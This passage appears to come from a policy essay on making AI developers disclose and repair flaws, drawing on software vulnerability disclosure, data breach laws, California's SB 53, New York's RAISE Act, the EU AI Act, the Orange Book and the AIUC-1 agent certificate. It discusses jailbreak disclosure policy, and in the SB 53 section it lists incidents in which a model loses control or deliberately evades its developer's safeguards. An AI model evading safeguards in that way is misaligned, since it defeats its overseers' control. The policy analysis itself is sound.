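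Requiring developers to publicly register each evaluation before it begins would be useful even if some reports stayed secret. If a developer hired ten evaluators and published only the most favorable report, readers would know that nine were missing. Medical journals have required researchers to register clinical trials in advance since 2005 for much the same reason.

### Do deadlines speed up repairs?

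The best evidence on publishing flaws comes from ordinary software. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) studied how quickly vendors released patches, using records from the response center CERT and the website SecurityFocus. At any given moment, a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch if the flaw was already public.

Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) found in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* that vendors patched a shared flaw faster when more vendors had it, even if some of the others sold to a different market. One likely reason is that the first vendor to announce a patch makes the flaw public, which leaves the slower vendors exposed.

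The best-known deadline comes from Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used products. It gives vendors 90 days to release a fix, with up to 14 more if the fix is nearly ready. It publishes the details of the flaw 30 days after the fix is released, or at the deadline if there is no fix.

For more than a decade before the deadline, Google's researchers let vendors decide when to publish flaws. Many repairs took over six months, and some never came. Under the deadline, vendors fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time. Techzine reports that the average repair took 67 days in 2019 and 52 in 2021.

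These figures have no comparison group, so they can't show how many vendors would have met the deadline without the threat. Google Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its reports over other people's reports that had no deadline. Part of the gain may therefore have come from delaying fixes for other flaws.

In July 2025 Google Project Zero began a trial of earlier announcements. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it now names the vendor, the product and the deadline, but gives no technical details (Willis 2025). On November 3, 2026, its *Reporting Transparency* list showed six overdue flaws. Five were in Android or Pixel, both Google products, and two of those had been open for 231 days. Publicity evidently doesn't always get flaws fixed on time, even at the company that runs the list. A company's own testers rarely embarrass it in public, but AI developers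 could easily copy the idea.

Publishing a working attack before a patch exists is riskier. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes a study of 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. Publishing attack code early gave criminals a head start and didn't make companies fix the flaws faster. However, the study left out flaws that vendors repaired before criminals could exploit them. The threat of publication may work better than publication itself, in which case a rule should leave time for repairs.

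### Do customers punish security failures?

Disclosure might also raise the developer's share of the harm by driving customers away. In the patching example, a developer that bears 5% of the harm would switch to the root-cause fix if lost customers raised its share above 9%. American laws that make companies tell people when their personal data has been stolen were supposed to work partly this way.

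*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated that these laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. According to an earlier draft, the study used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to compare states before and after they adopted a law. By the end of that period, 45 states had adopted one.

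The effect is small, and the estimate changed as the data grew. Schneier reported in *State Data Breach Notification Laws* that an early version of the study, with data up to 2007, found a reduction of only about 2%. The laws could have worked by prompting victims to freeze their credit or companies to improve their security, and the 6.1% combines both effects. Only the security improvements are comparable to an AI developer repairing its model.

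Researchers couldn't measure the effect of data breach disclosure laws simply by counting breaches, because the laws made companies reveal breaches they would once have kept quiet. Reported AI incidents will probably rise under the new AI disclosure laws for the same reason, so a rise in the first few years wouldn't show that models were becoming less safe.

Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested directly whether a company lost customers after disclosing a data breach. In 2014 the hardware chain Home Depot disclosed that criminals had stolen 56 million card numbers. Customers could easily switch to Lowe's, its main rival, if there was one nearby. So the researchers compared 188 Home Depot stores that had a Lowe's within three miles with 114 that didn't, over 20 weeks.

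Stores with a rival nearby showed no sign of losing business. The sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a 15% fall, but a fall of more than about 5% in customer visits is unlikely. This evidence covers one retailer over a few months. A bank using an AI model may care more about security than someone buying paint does, but it may also have built its systems around that model and find it hard to switch.

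Notifying a regulator may matter more than notifying customers. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* summarizes research by Aniket Kesari, who compared different breach notification laws. Basic disclosure to consumers had small effects, while requiring companies to notify state regulators cut reports of identity theft by about 10%. Laws that also required notice of low-risk breaches increased reports of identity theft by 4%. People may have stopped paying attention after too many warnings, and an AI regulator could likewise overlook a serious fault among many trivial ones.

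### What does the law now require?

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, was the first state law to require standardized safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and a description of any third-party involvement. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that these disclosures can go in a system card.

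Frontier developers also have to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the covered incidents, including loss of control that causes injury and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. The statute's text, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires each report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. That list doesn't include the cause, the fix or whether other developers' models have the same weakness.

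The public may not see these reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that they are exempt from the state's public records law, though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Kesari's findings suggest that confidential reports can still do some good, provided the officials who receive them can act on them.

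New York's RAISE Act is similar. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) gives its effective date as January 1, 2027. Its heaviest duties also start at $500 million in revenue. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's stop at $1 million per violation. The New York law also requires developers to disclose who owns them, which could reveal whether an evaluator's parent company has a stake in a developer.

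The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. Developers have to publish a summary of their training data. Those whose models pose systemic risks must also test them and report serious incidents to the EU AI Office. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice also send the office any available reports from independent outside evaluators. They do so only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so a developer can withhold a report by writing a strict enough contract.

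The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices rather than AI in particular. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. They must also send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The duty doesn't apply until an attack is known, so until then a red team can still find a flaw, sell it and keep it secret. The act may also not cover an AI model that people use only through a website.

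| Law | Status | What developers report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours in the December 2025 version |
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Serious incidents, for models with systemic risk | Without undue delay |
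| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting began in September 2026 | Flaws under attack and severe security incidents | 24 hours for the first warning |

The New York deadline in the table comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

These laws require little disclosure about the contract between evaluator and developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, called for public disclosure of how much time and access an outside evaluator got, whether the developer paid it and whether the developer limited what it could say. SB 53 requires only a description of the evaluator's involvement. A developer could truthfully write that an outside firm red-teamed its model without adding that the firm had four days and needed permission to publish.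 Including those facts would add a few lines to a system card.

### Who should hear about an AI flaw?

A jailbreak that works on one developer's model often works on other developers' models. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want a system that sends each report to everyone who may need to act on it, including competing developers and companies that build products on the model. At present, a tester may not know whom to tell. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said he usually wrote a paper and posted it online.

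At the same workshop, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a framework called coordinated flaw disclosure. It adapts the software industry's disclosure procedures to AI, with automated checks of each report and a way to settle disputes over whether something counts as a flaw. Software researchers can look up a known flaw in a shared catalogue, but AI has no common list of products and weaknesses.

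Suppose a tester sends a new jailbreak to a shared reporting center. The center confirms that it works, finds that four developers' models are vulnerable and tells all four on the same day. Each developer then knows that the others may announce a repair first, and software vendors patched faster in that situation. If the weakness returned in one developer's model a year later under the same catalogue number, that developer's board could see that the earlier repair had been superficial.

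Commercial evaluators would need a reason to take part, because one that can sell a jailbreak to four developers for 5 each would give up 20 by reporting it for free. The center would probably have to pay for their reports, perhaps from a pooled fund, or rely mainly on academics and volunteers.

People may also be reluctant to report their own mistakes. Bommasani and colleagues point to aviation, where NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the regulator. A separate body could collect AI reports in the same way, so employees and evaluators wouldn't have to admit mistakes directly to the agency that might fine them.

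### Protecting uninvited testers

Researchers who test a model uninvited have no client to please, but they face legal risks. Many developers' terms of service prohibit some kinds of safety research, so a researcher who breaks a model's safeguards could lose access to it or be sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbor, a promise not to punish good-faith testing.

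Security researchers already have some protection of this kind. But Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council told the Stanford HAI workshop that laws written for security testing need to cover other AI risks explicitly, such as discrimination and harmful outputs. Otherwise, someone who makes a model leak a password may have better protection than someone who shows it gives dangerous medical advice.

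A safe harbor needs limits, since a criminal caught attacking a model could claim to be doing research. It could require testers to avoid other people's data, stop once they have shown that a flaw exists, and tell the developer before publishing. These testers usually see a model only after its release, so they can't replace an evaluator with early access. But they can show that the evaluator missed something obvious, which gives evaluators a reason to be careful.

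Evaluators' own staff may need protection too. Bommasani and colleagues discuss whether whistleblower laws should cover contractors as well as employees. If the laws did, a tester whose employer had hidden a serious finding to keep a client could legally report it to the government, but might still struggle to find another job in such a small industry.

### Would publication help attackers?

Google Project Zero argues that publishing a few unpatched flaws hardly helps attackers. A disclosure usually reveals only one part of what an attack needs, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have found another flaw. This argument is much weaker for jailbreaks, because someone with no technical skill can paste a copied prompt into a chat window.

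A public notice can name the type of weakness, the models affected and the date of the report without including the prompt, while developers receive the full details privately. Bommasani and colleagues similarly accept general descriptions of risk but want specific flaws reported first to those who can fix them.

But when anyone can download a model's weights, the developer can release a repaired version but can't change the copies people already have, so a published attack may work on those copies indefinitely. For these models, there is a good case for permanently withholding the most dangerous details, such as a way to get instructions for making a pathogen.

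Keeping a flaw secret is also risky, because attackers with similar AI tools may find it themselves. Customers who know that a model is vulnerable can at least restrict what it does. For example, a bank could disconnect an AI agent from customer records until the developer repairs the model.

### What if there is no quick repair?

A programmer can often trace a software flaw to a few lines of code, but an AI developer may not know why a jailbreak works. Blocking the known prompts might take a week, while retraining the model could take months and create new problems. A 90-day deadline would encourage developers to just block the prompts, and if any repair were enough to allow publication, they could meet every deadline without fixing the cause.

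Computer hardware raises a similar difficulty. Google extended its deadline to 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processor design, but it had made such exceptions in only ten of 2,103 cases. An AI rule would probably need more exceptions. It could give a developer a short deadline to protect users and a longer one to remove the cause, with a public notice if tests show that reworded attacks still work.

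Some developers will decide that a repair isn't worth the cost. Schoen (2022) found that vendors refused to fix 14 of 376 flaws. When a vendor refuses, Google Project Zero publishes the details of the flaw and its own assessment of the vendor's response. If an AI developer refuses to repair a flaw, a notice of the refusal could help customers, insurers and courts without describing the attack.

### Would developers commission fewer tests?

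A developer that has to publish bad results may choose not to test. Suppose a test costs 4 and would help the developer avoid losses of 6, for a gain of 2. If there is an even chance of a bad result, and publishing one would lose the developer 10 in sales, the expected loss from publication is 5, so testing leaves it 3 worse off on average. It skips the test, and users are less safe than if results could stay private.

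If the developer has time to fix the fault before publication, and so loses only 2 in sales from a bad report, it gains 1 by testing, so it tests. The Home Depot study also suggests that lost sales may be smaller than developers fear. If so, publication would deter testing less, but it would also penalize faults less.

Lawsuits may worry developers more than lost sales, so legal protection for faults that they promptly repair would help here too.

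Nobody seems to have measured whether mandatory publication reduces AI testing. The first evidence may come from comparing how many outside evaluations developers cited before and after SB 53 took effect, though the law could change what they cite as well as what they commission. Where an audit is compulsory, as it will be in Illinois from 2028, a developer can't avoid bad findings by not hiring an auditor. It can still ask for a narrow audit, so the scope should be public even if parts of the findings are not.

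## Would purchasing conditions help?

Purchasing conditions could help if a large buyer has its own experts test a product and is willing to reject one that fails. If the buyer only asks for a certificate, suppliers will mostly compete to get certificates. The American government spent decades trying to make software more secure through its purchasing, with disappointing results. Companies that buy AI agents are now starting to ask for certificates too.

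### What a buyer can demand

Even without a new law, a large customer can specify the test, choose the evaluator, withhold payment until a fault is fixed, or refuse to buy.

In the earlier patching example, a developer that bears none of the harm pays 25 to patch and 34 for the root-cause fix, so the fix costs it 9 more. A contract that requires the fix and earns the developer a profit of 10 would make the fix worthwhile. A contract that earns it 5 would not, but two such contracts from different customers could.

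The buyer also has to tell a fix from a patch. It could hold back part of the price for a year and keep the money if its testers reopen the fault. Suppose patches fail four times in five and a fix costs the developer 9 more than a patch. If the buyer holds back 10, a developer that chooses the patch loses 8 on average, which is less than the extra cost of the fix. If the buyer holds back 12, the average loss rises to 9.6, so the developer would choose the fix.

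An evaluator that works for the buyer has no commercial reason to please the developer. It may want to please the buyer instead. Buyers usually want an accurate answer, but a manager who has already promised the board a new AI system may not want one.

### The Orange Book

In August 1983 the US Defense Department published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, which graded computer systems' security from D, the lowest, to A1. Anderson and Fuloria explain that computers processing classified information at more than one level of secrecy had to be certified, which created a market for evaluated systems. According to O'Reilly's *Appendix C. The Orange Book, FIPS PUBS, and the Common Criteria*, standards become important very quickly when the government both writes them and is one of the largest customers.

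The evaluators worked for the government or its research centers and were willing to disappoint large companies. An early draft had named IBM's RACF security software as a candidate for grade C2. In 1984 the evaluators gave it only a C1, apparently because it couldn't guarantee that a new file contained no data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought this safeguard would slow computers down too much, but a competing product had it and earned a C2.

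This example comes from *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) by Lipner, who reviewed the criteria before publication and later ran Microsoft's secure development program. He describes the process as strict but slow and often unpredictable. Evaluators demanded detailed design documents even for the lower grades, so vendors hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but didn't guide the programmers. Unlike evaluators paid by the developer, who have a reason to ask for too little, these evaluators lost nothing by asking for too much.

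A vendor also needed a government sponsor before it could begin an evaluation, and then often waited two or three years, by which time its product had fallen behind the market. An AI evaluation that slow would certify models that were already obsolete.

The Orange Book's designers expected vendors to start with the lower grades and move up as demand grew. But Digital Equipment cancelled a high-security product in 1990 because too few customers wanted it, and IBM gave its own B2 system to a consulting company instead of continuing to market it. The higher grades required controls that stop secret information from reaching people without clearance, whatever individual users want. In a Navy experiment, a message system built on these controls was almost unusable.

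The government then concentrated on the lower grades. A 1987 policy, with the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Lipner's figures show 20 completed evaluations from 1984 to 1990, or about three a year, and 56 from 1991 to 1998, or seven a year. Some of these were repeat evaluations of new versions. Only 15 of the 76 were for the three highest grades.

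So the purchasing rule got the government more evaluated products, mostly at the level it asked for. The basic features that C2 required are common today, but Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway. He concludes that the government was too small a market to change how vendors built their products.

According to Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, the criteria also became harder to apply as computers joined networks, because the grades were explicitly written for standalone computers. A purchasing standard written for chatbots could be similarly hard to apply to agents.

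### Did later schemes work better?

The Common Criteria, which replaced the Orange Book, did no better at first. In the late 1990s people began finding and publishing flaws in commercial products, and Lipner reports that evaluated products withstood attack no better than others. He gives no numbers, but the scheme's members eventually reached a similar conclusion about their detailed examinations. In 2014 the American branch announced that broad evaluations of operating systems didn't improve security enough to justify their cost, and limited itself to narrow tests of specific features.

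A certificate can still be good for sales. Anderson and Fuloria describe how Oracle had several products evaluated under the Common Criteria and advertised its products as "unbreakable". People soon found several flaws in them, but senior Oracle staff maintained that the campaign had sold a lot of software.

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme is more encouraging. Since 2014 the government has required suppliers for some contracts to take five basic precautions, including using firewalls and installing security updates promptly. The government reports that organizations with these precautions make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. Careful organizations are more likely to join such a scheme, so the precautions can't account for the whole difference. But they plausibly reduce claims, because they are cheap, block common attacks and protect the organization that takes them. For AI models,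 nobody has a similarly short list of precautions that would prevent most jailbreaks.

### The form that vendors no longer have to sign

After a presidential order in May 2021, the American government tried a much lighter requirement. It told software vendors to attest that they followed certain secure development practices. A single form for all agencies followed in March 2024 (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*, 2026). If a vendor couldn't sign, an agency that wanted to keep using its product had to ask the White House budget office for more time.

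Vought (2026), the director of the budget office, cancelled the requirement on January 23, 2026, in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, calling the process "unproven and burdensome". Each agency now decides for itself whether to use the form or to write contracts that let it demand a list of a product's components. According to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026), the administration had already withdrawn a directive to make the form part of federal purchasing regulations.

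In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner disagrees that the form was a burden. Writing for SAFECode, an association of software companies, he points out that vendors only had to state that they followed the practices, and one statement covered the whole government. If each agency now sets its own requirements, vendors may spend time on paperwork that they could have spent on security.

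Lipner is probably right about the cost, but careless vendors could sign the form as easily as careful ones, apart from the legal risk of lying to the government, so agencies learned little from it about which products were safe. The form's main strength was that every agency asked for the same thing. AI buyers could keep that advantage by all requiring the same test instead of a signature.

### AI purchasing requirements

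The American government already sets some conditions for the AI it buys. A White House memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, tells agencies to buy language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A model could meet both conditions and still be easy to jailbreak.

Companies are more interested in security. In 2025 a startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents. It covers risks such as prompt injection and unauthorized actions. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) reports that certification involves thousands of simulated attacks based on real incidents, with new tests at least every quarter.

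The AICPA, the accountants' body that sets the criteria for SOC 2 reports, joined in last October. It and AIUC now offer a joint review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). An accountant performs a SOC 2 examination of the supplier's controls, and AIUC-1 adds technical tests of the agent. The SOC 2 criteria may soon change, as the AICPA is taking comments on new ones until January 15, 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026).

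Quarterly retesting is a real improvement on an annual audit. Suppose an update introduces a fault at a random time, and each test has a 60% chance of catching it. With annual tests, the fault would last 14 months on average before a test caught it. With quarterly tests, it would last three and a half months. (This assumes that a fault missed once is no harder to find the next time, which is optimistic if the tests never change.)

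Desai calls the joint offering a promising step. Her firm, Schellman, was the first auditor that AIUC accredited, so she is not a neutral judge. Still, she sensibly advises buyers to find out who did the assessment, which safeguards it covered and what it left out.

### What is an AIUC-1 certificate worth?

*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the security executive Zeltser, offers the most useful critique. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides which of its products to certify, and with which tools and data. A buyer could easily use an agent that nobody tested. The supplier also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. A supplier can pass some of the safety controls with paperwork alone.

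AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. Its founders argue that the insurance keeps them honest, because AIUC would lose money if certified agents caused damage.

How well this works depends on what share of its certified agents AIUC insures. Suppose AIUC earns 50 from a client it would lose by being strict, and a weak agent leads to 100 in insurance claims. If AIUC insures one in five of the weak agents it certifies, leniency costs it an average of 20 per weak agent, which is less than the 50 it earns. Strictness would be more profitable only if AIUC insured more than half of them. If another insurer carries most of the risk, AIUC's own share of the claims also has to be large enough to outweigh what it earns by being lenient.

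Buyers have some influence over the AIUC-1 standard. KPMG says it is joining a consortium of more than 250 corporate security leaders who help shape it. That is healthier than letting suppliers write the tests, as the makers of high-security locks in effect did, although KPMG also has a certified AI system of its own. The Cloud Security Alliance lets certified suppliers display an AIUC-1 mark in its registry, where corporate buyers compare suppliers. The mark is convenient, but it hides the details that Zeltser and Desai want buyers to check.

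Nobody has yet published a comparison of how often certified and uncertified agents fail. AIUC could start one with its own insurance claims, as long as it accounted for differences between the companies.

### Safer models or more certificates?

A supplier will usually look for the cheapest way to meet a condition, so the wording of the contract matters a great deal.

| What the contract requires | Cheapest way to comply |
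|---|---|
| A signed statement | Sign it |
| A certificate from any evaluator | Hire a lenient evaluator and certify a narrow version of the product |
| A pass on a published test | Patch the faults the test covers |
| A pass on unannounced attacks by the buyer's evaluator | Make the model harder to attack in general |
| A refund if a repaired fault returns | Fix the cause, if the refund is large enough |

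The last two conditions are the most likely to reward safer models, but they are expensive to enforce. A small company can't afford its own red team, so it will probably have to rely on a certificate. Small buyers could share an evaluator, or a government could publish the results of its own tests.

Most of the certified companies that KPMG names, such as Harvey and Cursor, sell products built on models that other companies developed. If an agent fails a test because of a weakness in the underlying model, the company selling it can add a filter or limit what the agent can do, but it can't retrain the model. The model's developer has a commercial reason to fix the weakness only if enough of these companies complain or threaten to switch to another model.

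### Can buyers walk away?

A buyer's threat to reject models that fail its test is weak when only a handful of developers sell frontier models. Suppose four models are good enough for a bank's purposes. If one fails the bank's test, the bank can buy one of the others. But if all four fail, as they might if the same jailbreak works on each of them, the bank has to relax the test or go without a model.

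A buyer in that position could rank the models and give most of its business to the safest. Each developer would then gain from being safer than its rivals, even if none could pass a strict test. The buyer would have to base the ranking on unannounced attacks, because developers would practice for any they knew about in advance.

Even a government may buy too little to change what a developer does, as happened with the Orange Book's higher grades. A $200 million contract is 1% of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion. The developer might rather lose the contract than delay a release for everyone else, or it might build a special version for the government and leave the public one unchanged.

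### Who does the buyer protect?

A bank will pay to stop an AI agent from leaking customer records, but it has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop the same model from helping a stranger hack a hospital.

In the patching example, users suffer harm worth 100 over five years. Suppose 30 of that falls on business customers and 70 on other people. The customers would be willing to pay the extra 9 for the root-cause fix, and everybody else would benefit too. But if the developer offers them a private filter for 5, they will buy that instead, and the harm to everybody else will continue.

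Governments should care more about bystanders, but the officials who buy software have a narrower job. Vought's memo makes each agency head responsible for the products on that agency's network. To protect other people, a government would have to require the same safeguards in every version of the model a developer sells, including versions the government never uses. It could also write the White House Accord's voluntary promises into its contracts, which would make those promises enforceable against any developer that wanted the government's business.
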